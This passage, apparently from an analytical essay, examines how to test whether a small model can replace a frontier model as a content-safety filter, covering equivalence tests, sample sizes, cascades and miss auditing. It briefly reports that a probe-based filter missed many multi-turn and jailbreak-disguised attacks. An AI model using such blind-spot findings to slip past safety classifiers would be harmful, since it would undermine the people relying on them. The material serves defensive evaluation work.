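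CVaR can also distinguish random failures from repeatable ones if testers run each input many times and average its losses before computing CVaR. If each failure counts as a loss of 1, the average loss on the worst 0.1% of inputs is 0.001 for a model that fails at random on 0.1% of runs, and 1 for a model that always fails on the same 0.1% of inputs. With only one run per input, the two models have the same CVaR on average.

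*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) applied CVaR to eleven large models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models judged each answer for bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability, and a formula combined their judgments into a risk score. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly equal average risk scores, 0.46 and 0.45, but Claude's average over the worst 5% of prompts was higher, at 3.78 compared with 3.50 for Gemini.

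In the main results of Abhishek and colleagues, models rank the same by average score as by their worst 5%, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places, and the difference between those two is only 8%. On these prompts, the average was already a good guide to the worst 5%. The results don't show the gap that Abhishek and colleagues argue is possible, in which models with similar averages differ more than twofold in their worst cases. The worst 5% is also about 45 prompts per model, far too many to isolate a failure that happens once in 1,000 requests.

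## What evidence would establish that two models are equivalent?

Showing that two models are equivalent requires setting a margin before the test, which is the largest difference that would be acceptable, and then collecting enough data to rule out anything larger. A finding of "no significant difference" is not enough, because it can be reached without setting a margin or ruling out larger differences.

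Suppose a frontier model and a small model screen the same 100 harmful messages. The frontier model catches 10 that the small model misses, and the small model catches 5 that the frontier model misses. The frontier model's recall is therefore 5 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.5 to 12.5 points. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant. But it also includes a 12-point difference, which would mean the small model has a serious weakness. Shieh stresses in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (2016) that failing to find a difference doesn't by itself support a conclusion of equivalence.

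### Testing for a difference

The usual test for comparing two models on the same items is McNemar's, published in 1947. It uses only the items that exactly one model gets right. If the models are equally accurate, each of these items is as likely to favour one model as the other, like a coin toss. Fifteen tosses split 10 to 5 or more unevenly about 30% of the time, so the result for the two filters would not be unusual if they were equally accurate.

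Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied a one-sided version of this test to compressed copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Rerunning the original model changed 1.3% of its results. One compressed copy differed from the original on 9.0% of about 25,000 questions and scored 0.79 points lower, a drop that chance would produce about once in 60,000 tests. Another copy differed on 8.7% of the questions but scored 0.04 points higher. Kübler and colleagues therefore consider churn a poor indicator that a model has got worse on average.

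The standard error of 0.19 points rules out an average loss of more than about 0.3 points from the original to the second copy, at 95% confidence. McNemar's test alone doesn't show that the second copy is as good as the original.

### Testing for equivalence

The standard test of equivalence consists of two one-sided tests, or TOST. One checks whether the data rule out the small model being worse by the margin or more, and the other checks the same for it being better. Passing both at the 5% level means that the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the models lies entirely within the margin on either side of zero.

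A non-inferiority test checks only whether the small model is at most slightly worse, whereas an equivalence test also checks whether it is at most slightly better. Non-inferiority is usually what matters when a cheaper model replaces an expensive one, because better performance is not a problem. Confidence levels vary by convention. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) uses a 95% interval for non-inferiority and a 90% interval for equivalence, while *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends 95% for both.

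Small models can pass such tests. Brom measured how many labelled examples the small classifier Laya needed to be non-inferior to Jev, a proprietary decision model, with a margin of 2 points. The number ranged from 250 to 8,000 depending on the subject, and on one dataset none of the numbers Brom tried was enough.

Of the 1,707 comparisons of compressed models that Singh collected, 1,207 (71%) neither passed a test of equivalence within 2 points nor showed a significant difference. Only 121 passed the equivalence test, and 390 showed a significant difference. These two groups overlap slightly, because a difference can be statistically significant and still smaller than the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, has four models that are clear examples. Each did significantly better in one language by McNemar's test, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points and the margin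 was 10.

*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) shows how to report a parity claim well. On 635 items, GPT-5.3-chat with some added processing steps was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within a margin of 5 points. Against Claude Opus 4.6, equivalence held only with a 7-point margin, so the paper claims only near-parity. GPT-4.1, included as a control, failed the same test and would have needed a 12-point margin to pass.

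That control matters because a poor test makes any two models look alike. Medical researchers say such a test lacks assay sensitivity, according to *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*. If a frontier model leads by 10 points on the hardest tenth of the items and ties on the rest, its average lead is 1 point, and a large enough test would correctly show that the models are equivalent within 2 points on average. Bad labels also make models look more alike, since random errors in 10% of yes/no labels shrink any true gap in accuracy by a fifth.

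### Choosing a margin

The margin should reflect how much harm the extra errors would do, but evaluators often base it on something else. Brom chose 2 points because it was the smallest margin that a test of 2,000 items could support, and advises using a smaller one when errors would have serious consequences. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses 3 points, which is less than the smallest gain it measured (5.2 points) between a 3-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one. That margin makes sense for a buyer deciding whether the larger model is worth the money, but it isn't based on the harm that errors would do.

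*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) sets its equivalence margin at 0.005 AUROC, partly because a smaller difference would hardly matter in heart-disease screening. That margin would be much too loose for a filter limited to a 1% false-alarm rate, because a 50-point lead in recall at every false-alarm rate up to 1% adds only 0.005 to AUROC.

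When models are very accurate, a margin in percentage points can also hide a large relative difference in error rates. Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026), in *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, tested a detector of AI-generated speech made by Resemble AI, where most of them work. They declared groups of speakers equivalent if the 99% interval for the difference in accuracy stayed within 2 points, and they point out that three large medical trials used margins of 3.5 to 12 points. The detector's error rate was 1.3% for speakers from the eastern United States and 2.3% for those from the west. The two groups counted as equivalent, although the interval excluded zero.

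If a frontier model used as a filter misses 1% of threats, an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points on recall would let its replacement miss three times as many. Even a margin of half a point would allow 50% more misses.

The evaluator has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise anyone can pick the smallest margin that the data happen to satisfy. This is official policy for drug trials, and Brom cites the US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on non-inferiority trials.

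### How many items a test needs

The number of items needed depends on the margin and on churn, the share of items that only one model gets right. Each item scores +1 if only the small model gets it right, −1 if only the frontier model does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the small model's accuracy minus the frontier model's. If the models are equally accurate, the variance of a single score equals the churn, so the standard error of the average over n items is √(churn/n).

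To pass a non-inferiority test, the small model's observed difference has to be at least z₁ standard errors above the negative margin, where z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% risk of approving a model that is worse by the full margin. If the models are truly equal, the observed difference will be no lower than z₂ standard errors below zero 80% of the time, where z₂ is 0.842. The margin therefore has to cover z₁ + z₂ standard errors, which gives

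n = (z₁ + z₂)² × churn ÷ margin²

With 12% churn, the median in Singh's collection, and a margin of 2 points, the test needs 6.18 × 0.12 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,855 items. It would need 7,722 if we treated the two models' results as separate samples instead of pairing them.

Singh gives 1,855 items as the requirement for a two-sided equivalence test with 80% power (an 80% chance that truly equal models pass). This appears to be a mistake. Singh correctly explains in an appendix why z₁ should be one-sided, but doesn't adjust z₂. Equal models can fail an equivalence test because the small model looks either too bad or too good by chance. For 80% to pass, each kind of failure can happen only 10% of the time, so z₂ has to be 1.282. Shieh's formula for a true difference of zero makes the same adjustment. This raises the requirement to 2,570 items; with 1,855, equal models have only a 60% chance of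 passing. The smaller number is correct for a non-inferiority test.

| Churn | Margin | Items for non-inferiority | Items for equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 points | 310 | 429 |
| 2% | 0.5 points | 4,947 | 6,852 |
| 12% | 2 points | 1,855 | 2,570 |
| 12% | 0.5 points | 29,677 | 41,107 |
| 28% | 2 points | 4,328 | 5,995 |
| 28% | 0.5 points | 69,245 | 95,916 |

The last two rows use the churn estimated earlier for a small task-trained classifier and a large general model on tweets. Parity claims usually compare models like these, so the figures for compressed models are probably too low for such claims. All the figures assume that the two models are exactly equal. If the small model is actually 1 point worse and the margin is 2 points, it is only 1 point from the margin, and a non-inferiority test with 12% churn needs about 7,400 items.

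The items must also be independent. *Stateful CARS* (2026) compares versions of an AI agent in six experiments on the same 15 tasks, and counts the results as 15 independent units, not 90. The average difference in reward was zero to three decimal places, but four of the six experiments failed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.10 because their confidence intervals were too wide. Two experiments with the same model and settings gave differences of −0.133 and +0.133. When items come in groups, such as several messages from one account, *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) offers a non-inferiority test that accounts for the grouping.

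F1 needs a different method because it isn't an average of scores for individual items. A tester can repeatedly draw random samples of the items with replacement, compute the difference between the two models' F1 on each sample, and use the spread of those differences to calculate a confidence interval.

### Recall on rare cases

Recall is measured only on harmful messages. If two filters disagree on 2% of these, a non-inferiority test with a margin of half a percentage point needs about 4,950 harmful messages. If 1% of traffic is harmful, finding that many means labelling about 495,000 random messages. The 2% figure is also optimistic. Two filters that each have 95% recall and miss messages independently would disagree on 9.5% of harmful messages, and the test would then need about 23,500 of them.

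Testers can label fewer messages by running both models on all 495,000 and labeling only those on which they disagree. Messages on which the models agree add nothing to the difference, whatever the correct label. If the models disagree on 2% of the harmful messages and 1% of the harmless ones, testers label about 5,000 messages, of which about 99 are harmful. Labeling only the disagreements doesn't bias the count of extra misses. Converting that count into a difference in recall requires an estimate of how many messages are harmful, but testers can avoid this by stating the margin as extra misses per million messages. Here, half a point of recall is 50 extra misses per million. This method doesn't find threats that both models missed.

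Collecting harmful messages from convenient places can bias the comparison. If every example comes from messages that the frontier model flagged, its recall on the sample will be 100%, and the small model can only tie or lose. If the examples come from messages that an earlier version of the small model flagged, the bias will probably favor the small model. Random sampling at known rates avoids this. A tester might label every message that either model flagged and a random one in 100 of the rest, then count each harmful message found among the rest as 100. The estimate is unbiased, but a few harmful messages found among the rest can change it a lot.

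Testers can also drop questions on which the models are unlikely to differ. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on 12,032 exam questions, with some randomness in its answers, and found 5,604 questions on which its result never changed. Removing them nearly halved the test but lost 14% of the disagreements with one compressed copy of the model and 11% with another. The lost disagreements include any questions that the original reliably got right and the copy got wrong, which are especially important to a safety tester. Removing questions also makes the remaining gap larger in percentage points, so a margin chosen for the full test no longer means the same thing. For a small model with its own architecture and training data, the frontier model's unstable answers may be a poor guide to where the two will disagree.

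### When every slice has to pass

An overall test can approve a model that fails on one kind of threat, so a cautious developer might require the small model to pass a non-inferiority test on every slice. If the model is worse by at least the margin on one slice, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that slice's test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. The developer therefore doesn't need to correct for the number of tests, as long as one failure is enough to reject the model.

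Requiring a pass on every slice can reject a model that truly equals the frontier model. If such a model has an 80% chance of passing on each of ten slices, and the results are independent, its chance of passing on all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Raising that to 80% requires a 97.8% chance on each slice, which takes about 2.2 times as many items per slice. With churn of 2% and a margin of half a percentage point, each slice would need about 10,700 harmful messages, for a total of 107,000.

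Müller and colleagues' data show that a test of equivalence can fail even when there is no real difference. They randomly divided each of four sets of recordings into halves of 1,280 and compared the detector's accuracy on the two halves. In two of the four sets, the halves failed the test of equivalence within 2 points.

A developer can limit the number of test cases needed by setting strict margins only for the few slices where misses would do the most harm, and wider margins for the others. If a critical slice has too few cases to establish equivalence even when the models are equal, widening its margin would only hide the lack of evidence.

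### What published claims report

Singh audited 17 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. They came from research papers, official descriptions of models and software vendors' documentation. One did not meet the audit's criteria. None of the other 16 included a margin declared in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible" or "matches", and six gave a numerical result. None was accompanied by item-by-item results for the tests behind the claim, though three had them for other tests.

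Test size was less of a problem. Eleven of the claims gave enough information to check, and by Singh's calculation ten of those rested on tests large enough for a margin of 2 points. The paper that introduced GPTQ, a method of compressing models to 4 bits, used 1,838 items but needed 2,010. Singh treats this case as uncertain because the test would be large enough if churn were somewhat lower. Under the corrected formula for equivalence, the paper needed about 2,780 items, so its test is too small even at the low end of Singh's range for churn, while the other ten tests are still large enough.

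A safety margin of half a point would change that result, because only six of the eleven tests are large enough to establish non-inferiority at that margin, and only four to establish equivalence. All these figures rely on churn that Singh estimated from other models, because none of the sources reported it. The 16 claims aren't a random sample, and none compares a small model with a separately trained frontier model. Singh doesn't call any of them false, and a claim can be true even if its published evidence doesn't establish it.

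Singh proposes a reporting standard with five requirements:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired test at that margin.
3. Report churn next to the difference in scores.
4. Give the number of items tested and the number required.
5. Release the results for each item.

The fifth requirement is probably the most useful, because it lets others apply their own margin or check a slice that the developer overlooked. Meeting it need not expose dangerous or private content. A list of item numbers with each model's result is enough to calculate churn, and adding each item's correct label and slice lets others compare misses. For a filter, a developer should meet the first four requirements separately for recall and false alarms, because a margin on accuracy alone could let misses rise if false alarms fell.

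Even a claim of equivalence that meets the standard applies only to the exact model tested. Singh compressed four models with two methods, running each compression five times with different samples of calibration text, and tested the results on two benchmarks. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the better method depended on the sample. A company that retrains its small classifier every month would therefore have to repeat the test each time.

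## When is the smaller model the safer choice in practice?

A small model is the safer choice when it can check traffic that a larger model would have to leave unchecked. If a filter checks a random part of the traffic, the share of violations it catches is the share it checks times its recall. A small model with 90% recall that checks everything catches 90% of violations. A frontier model with 96% recall that can check only 5% of the traffic catches 4.8%, and it would have to check almost 94% to match the small model. Even if the small model missed every death threat, random checks by the frontier model would be a poor replacement, because they would catch fewer than one threat in 20.

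### Speed, cost and control

Airbnb holds content back until its classifier returns a score, so Gibson and Elmalaha needed a model that could return the score within 200 milliseconds. The small model they tuned matched the best proprietary models' F1 and took 35 milliseconds at the median and about 85 at the 99th percentile. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 took about 900 milliseconds at the median and several seconds at the 99th percentile, so most of their scores would have come too late.

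Speed matters less if the operator can remove content after it appears. OpenAI sometimes runs its slow internal classifier in the background, so that users don't wait and the company can still step in. Removing content later may be good enough for a fraudulent listing if days pass before anyone falls for it, but the target of a threat may read it within seconds.

Which model is cheaper depends on traffic. At thousands of requests a minute, the frontier models in Airbnb's test cost about a hundred times as much as the one GPU that runs the small classifier. Below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute, the frontier models cost less, because the GPU costs the same even when idle. Thirty requests a minute is about 43,000 a day, so a small forum might well run a frontier model on every post, and the coverage argument would no longer apply. Gibson and Elmalaha also often prefer a frontier model with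 a good prompt for tasks that change from week to week.

A small model can give its operator more control, such as an adjustable threshold, which GPT-6.1 Sol lacks. Size is only part of the reason, because Jev, the proprietary decision model, returns a probability and so also has an adjustable threshold.

A company can keep private messages on its own computers if it runs the model there. OpenAI publishes the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard under the Apache 2.0 licence, so companies can run it themselves. Airbnb had to call the proprietary models through their vendors. A company could also run a large open model locally, but it would need more hardware.

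A company that holds a model's weights can also keep them unchanged. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) ran three small open models at fixed revisions but could select Cloudflare's hosted Clef only by name. Most of the requests in Rao and Callison-Burch's *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) named no fixed version, so they warn that later requests under the same model names may return different verdicts. Two models that tied in testing could therefore stop being tied after a vendor's update, even if the customer changed nothing.

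### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

The 5% that goes to the frontier model doesn't have to be chosen at random. In a cascade, a small model decides most cases and passes the uncertain ones to a larger model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use two thresholds. Their cascade treats cases that score at or below the lower threshold as harmless, flags those at or above the upper one, and leaves the rest to the larger model.

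We can work out the recall by dividing the harmful cases into three shares. Let *a* be the share that the small model flags outright, *u* the share it passes to the larger model, and *c* the share it confidently treats as harmless. If the larger model catches a share *r* of the harmful cases it receives, then

recall = a + u × r

Since *r* can't exceed 1, recall can't exceed a + u, which equals 1 − c. The small model's confident misses never reach the larger model, so improving the larger model can't recover them. The formula for the false-alarm rate has the same form but uses shares of the harmless cases.

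*r* may be well below the larger model's usual recall, because uncertain cases tend to be hard. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) proves more generally that a cascade's error rate depends on how both models perform on the cases the smaller model passes to the larger one. The cascade's cost rises in proportion to the number of those cases.

Suppose a million messages include 1,000 harmful ones. With a single threshold, the small model catches 900. In the cascade, it flags 800 outright, passes 130 to the larger model and confidently misses 70. The larger model catches 117 of the 130, or 90%. It also has to process about 50,000 harmless messages on which the small model had low confidence. Used alone, the larger model would catch 960 harmful messages.

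| Arrangement | Harmful messages caught | Messages the larger model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 900 | 0 |
| Small model passes on uncertain cases | 917 | about 50,000 |
| Both models on every message, with a flag from either enough | 960 to 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Even a perfect larger model would raise the cascade's total only to 930. Lowering the lower threshold would raise that limit, but the larger model would have to process more inputs. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes this trade-off for safety classifiers. In four of its five domains, F1 differed by only a few thousandths between a narrow and a wide uncertain range, so a developer who wants fewer misses should count them directly when choosing the range.

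A cascade with a poor first stage doesn't work well at any setting. *WebOverlay* (2026) tested a cascade for finding pop-ups and similar overlays on web pages. Halving the number of pages sent to the larger model lost about a third of the true cases, and the paper recommends running the larger model on every page when misses matter.

Confident misses are most likely on unfamiliar cases. Kisielewicz and colleagues tested a trained classifier on a type of web attack that was absent from its training data. They found that it gave 37% to 60% of these attacks a less than 5% probability of being an attack.

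One remedy is to train a separate router to choose which cases go to the larger model. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two guard models, one with 1 billion parameters and an F1 of 0.67, the other with 8 billion and an F1 of 0.71. Perfect routing, which would use the larger model only where it was right and the smaller one wrong (about 5% of cases), would give an F1 of 0.81. The trained router identified those cases with an F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.29 for a rule based on the small model's uncertainty. *Gatekeeper* (2025) instead tunes the small model to be less confident where it is wrong.

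### Results from real cascades

Published cascades save a lot of computation, but their effect on misses is often small or unknown. In *KidsNanny*, Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026) tested their company's filter for sexual images, which runs a fast image classifier before a 7-billion-parameter language model. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) used a 20-billion-parameter model to find candidate adult websites and a 30-billion-parameter model to check them. In *Filter-And-Refine*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) at TikTok put a low-compute router that looks for videos similar to known violations in front of a larger model.

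| Cascade | Misses | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | 73 of 683, against 75 with the first stage alone | 123 of 371, against 133 | 120 milliseconds per image, against 11.7 |
| Adult websites | 10 more than with the smaller model alone | 63 fewer | 25% of the larger model's time |
| TikTok videos | Not measured for videos the router dropped | Precision up 19% | 1.5% of the computation for running the larger model on everything |

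The second stage of the image filter mostly removed false alarms. But the filter also sends any image that contains text to the language model, even if the image classifier labels it safe. This is a sensible way to catch harmful images that the classifier confidently labels safe, because the rule doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence. The full system caught all 25 images in which the text was the main problem, but with so few images, the true miss rate could be 11%.

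In the website cascade, the larger model read only sites that the smaller one had flagged, so it could remove false alarms but not recover true cases the smaller one had missed. Losing 10 true cases to avoid 63 false alarms is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 6.3 times as harmful as a false alarm, which may be true for web research but not for child protection.

TikTok's router drops 97.5% of videos, and Wang and colleagues drew all 50,000 of their test videos from the remaining 2.5%. The accuracy figures from that test could have been the same even if the router had dropped half of all violations. The live system took 41% more moderation actions, with higher precision, so it probably caught more violations than the system it replaced, but we can't tell how many it missed.

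The results for Gemini are more favourable. The first stage is a probe, a small classifier that looks for requests for help with cyberattacks by reading the internal activations Gemini already computes. When the probe passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either classifier alone. A cascade could also beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues caution that the error bars are wide. Their error measure also weights a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a miss, so a lower error doesn't necessarily mean fewer misses.

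The two classifiers' different weaknesses probably explain the gain. The probe missed fewer attacks disguised with known jailbreaks than Flash did (2.4% compared with 8.7%), but more attacks spread over several conversation turns (26.3% compared with 13.5%). Anthropic also screens traffic with a probe first. According to *Exstill* (2026), this system adds about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month.

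How well a cascade works for grading AI answers depends on the task. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, used Jev to choose the better of two answers and passed uncertain pairs to GPT-6. With 31% of 1,610 pairs passed on, the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two harder sets, it had to pass on 74% of pairs to match GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that for one type of hallucination, passing cases on lowered balanced accuracy at every rate tested.

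In medicine, Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a cascade that checks chatbots' replies to health questions against a list of criteria. A cascade starting with Jev could match the best larger model at 16% of its cost. The cascade's accuracy was at most 2 points higher than that model's, even with thresholds chosen on the test data.

### Passing uncertain cases to people

Human review can catch errors that a larger model would also miss, but it costs more. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a review costs 64% as much as an undetected moderation error. In the paper's text test, GPT-4o mini made 150 errors in roughly 900 decisions. Sending reviewers the decisions with the smallest gap between the model's top two answers required 331 reviews, while using a classifier trained to predict the model's errors required 148.

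Bachar and colleagues report that the trained classifier cut the total cost to $38, from $127 if every error were left in place. That can't be right, because 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. The formula leaves out the cost of any error a reviewer catches, then subtracts that cost again.

The published figures imply that each method caught about 100 of the 150 errors. With the formula corrected, the total is about $122 for the trained classifier and $219 for the simpler method, so review is barely worthwhile at these prices. If an error cost as much as ten reviews, both methods would be worthwhile, because leaving every error in place would cost as much as 1,500 reviews, compared with about 650 for the trained classifier and 800 for the simpler method.

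### Running both models on every case

Running both models on every message avoids the cascade's limit on recall, because the larger model also classifies the harmful messages that the small model confidently passes. If a flag from either model is enough, a harmful message gets through only when both miss it. In the invented example, the two models would together catch 996 of 1,000 harmful messages if their misses were unrelated, but only 960 if the small model missed every message that the larger one missed.

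Real pairs can fall near either end of that range. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found that combining a probe with a small separate classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. The probe's scores were less correlated with that classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. But Rao and Callison-Burch found that larger models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident grading errors, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Some of those errors may instead reflect disputed human ratings, but the result is a reason not to assume that a larger model will correct a small one.

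This arrangement costs slightly more than the larger model alone and is at least as slow. It can also raise more false alarms. If one model wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and the other 0.5%, together they flag between 1% and 1.5%. The arrangement is a reasonable choice for low-volume traffic in which a miss could be very harmful.

### Checking for misses after launch

Reviewers who read only flagged messages never see what a filter missed. To estimate its recall, they also have to read a random sample of the messages it passed.

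Suppose a filter screens a million messages and flags 10,000, of which reviewers confirm 8,000 as harmful. The reviewers also read 3,000 of the 990,000 messages that it passed and find three harmful ones. That rate of 0.1% suggests about 990 misses in total and a recall of 8,000/8,990, or 89%. Because three is a small count, the 95% interval runs from about 200 to 2,900 misses, so recall could be from 73% to 98%. If the reviewers read 30,000 messages and found 30 harmful ones, the range for recall would narrow to between 85% and 92%.

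A frontier model can help with this audit even if it is too slow to act as the filter. The operator can run it overnight on a larger random sample of passed messages and ask people to read the ones it flags. People still have to read some messages that neither model flagged, to find any that both should have caught.

Labels that arrive late can make a filter look better than it is. Suppose a filter catches 900 harmful messages in a week and misses 100, but users have reported only 20 of the misses by the end of that week. Measured recall is then 900/920, or 98%, and falls towards 90% as more reports arrive. To compare two weeks fairly, the operator should count only reports that arrived within the same number of days of each week's end.

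The operator should also track how many messages the filter flags and how many it passes to a larger model. A sudden change in either number may mean that the traffic has changed. Steady numbers are weaker evidence that it hasn't, because the small model could confidently treat a new kind of threat as harmless, which would affect neither number. The random audits have to continue because they can catch such threats.

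Before replacing a model, the operator can review where the old and new versions disagree on live traffic, starting with the messages that only the old version flagged. A new first stage in a cascade also needs new thresholds. Li and colleagues found that about 100 labelled local examples could be enough if the threshold left room for sampling error. Leaving this margin cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%. A rare type of threat would require far more examples.

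Vendors can change hosted models, so these models need regular checks on a fixed set of messages. Some differences between checks will be noise. Rao and Callison-Burch ran Jev five times on one set of items, and about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. When they ran GPT-5.6 Luna twice on 82 other items, 11 verdicts changed.

### When a tie on averages is enough

An average score is enough to compare models when their errors do little harm, are about equally harmful and are easy to reverse. Airbnb also uses classifiers to recognise topics in reviews. If a model files a noise complaint under cleanliness, it does little harm, and anyone who notices can move the complaint. Two models with the same average score on a large random sample of recent reviews are therefore practically interchangeable, even if they misfile different reviews.

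The traffic also has to stay similar to the test sample, which is more likely when nobody gains from fooling the classifier. This condition is easier to meet when sorting guest reviews by topic than when filtering spam, because spammers have a strong reason to disguise their messages.

Errors can be reversed only if someone notices them in time. If Airbnb wrongly blocks a listing, the host can complain and get it restored, but if a filter misses a threat, the first person to notice may be the person being threatened.
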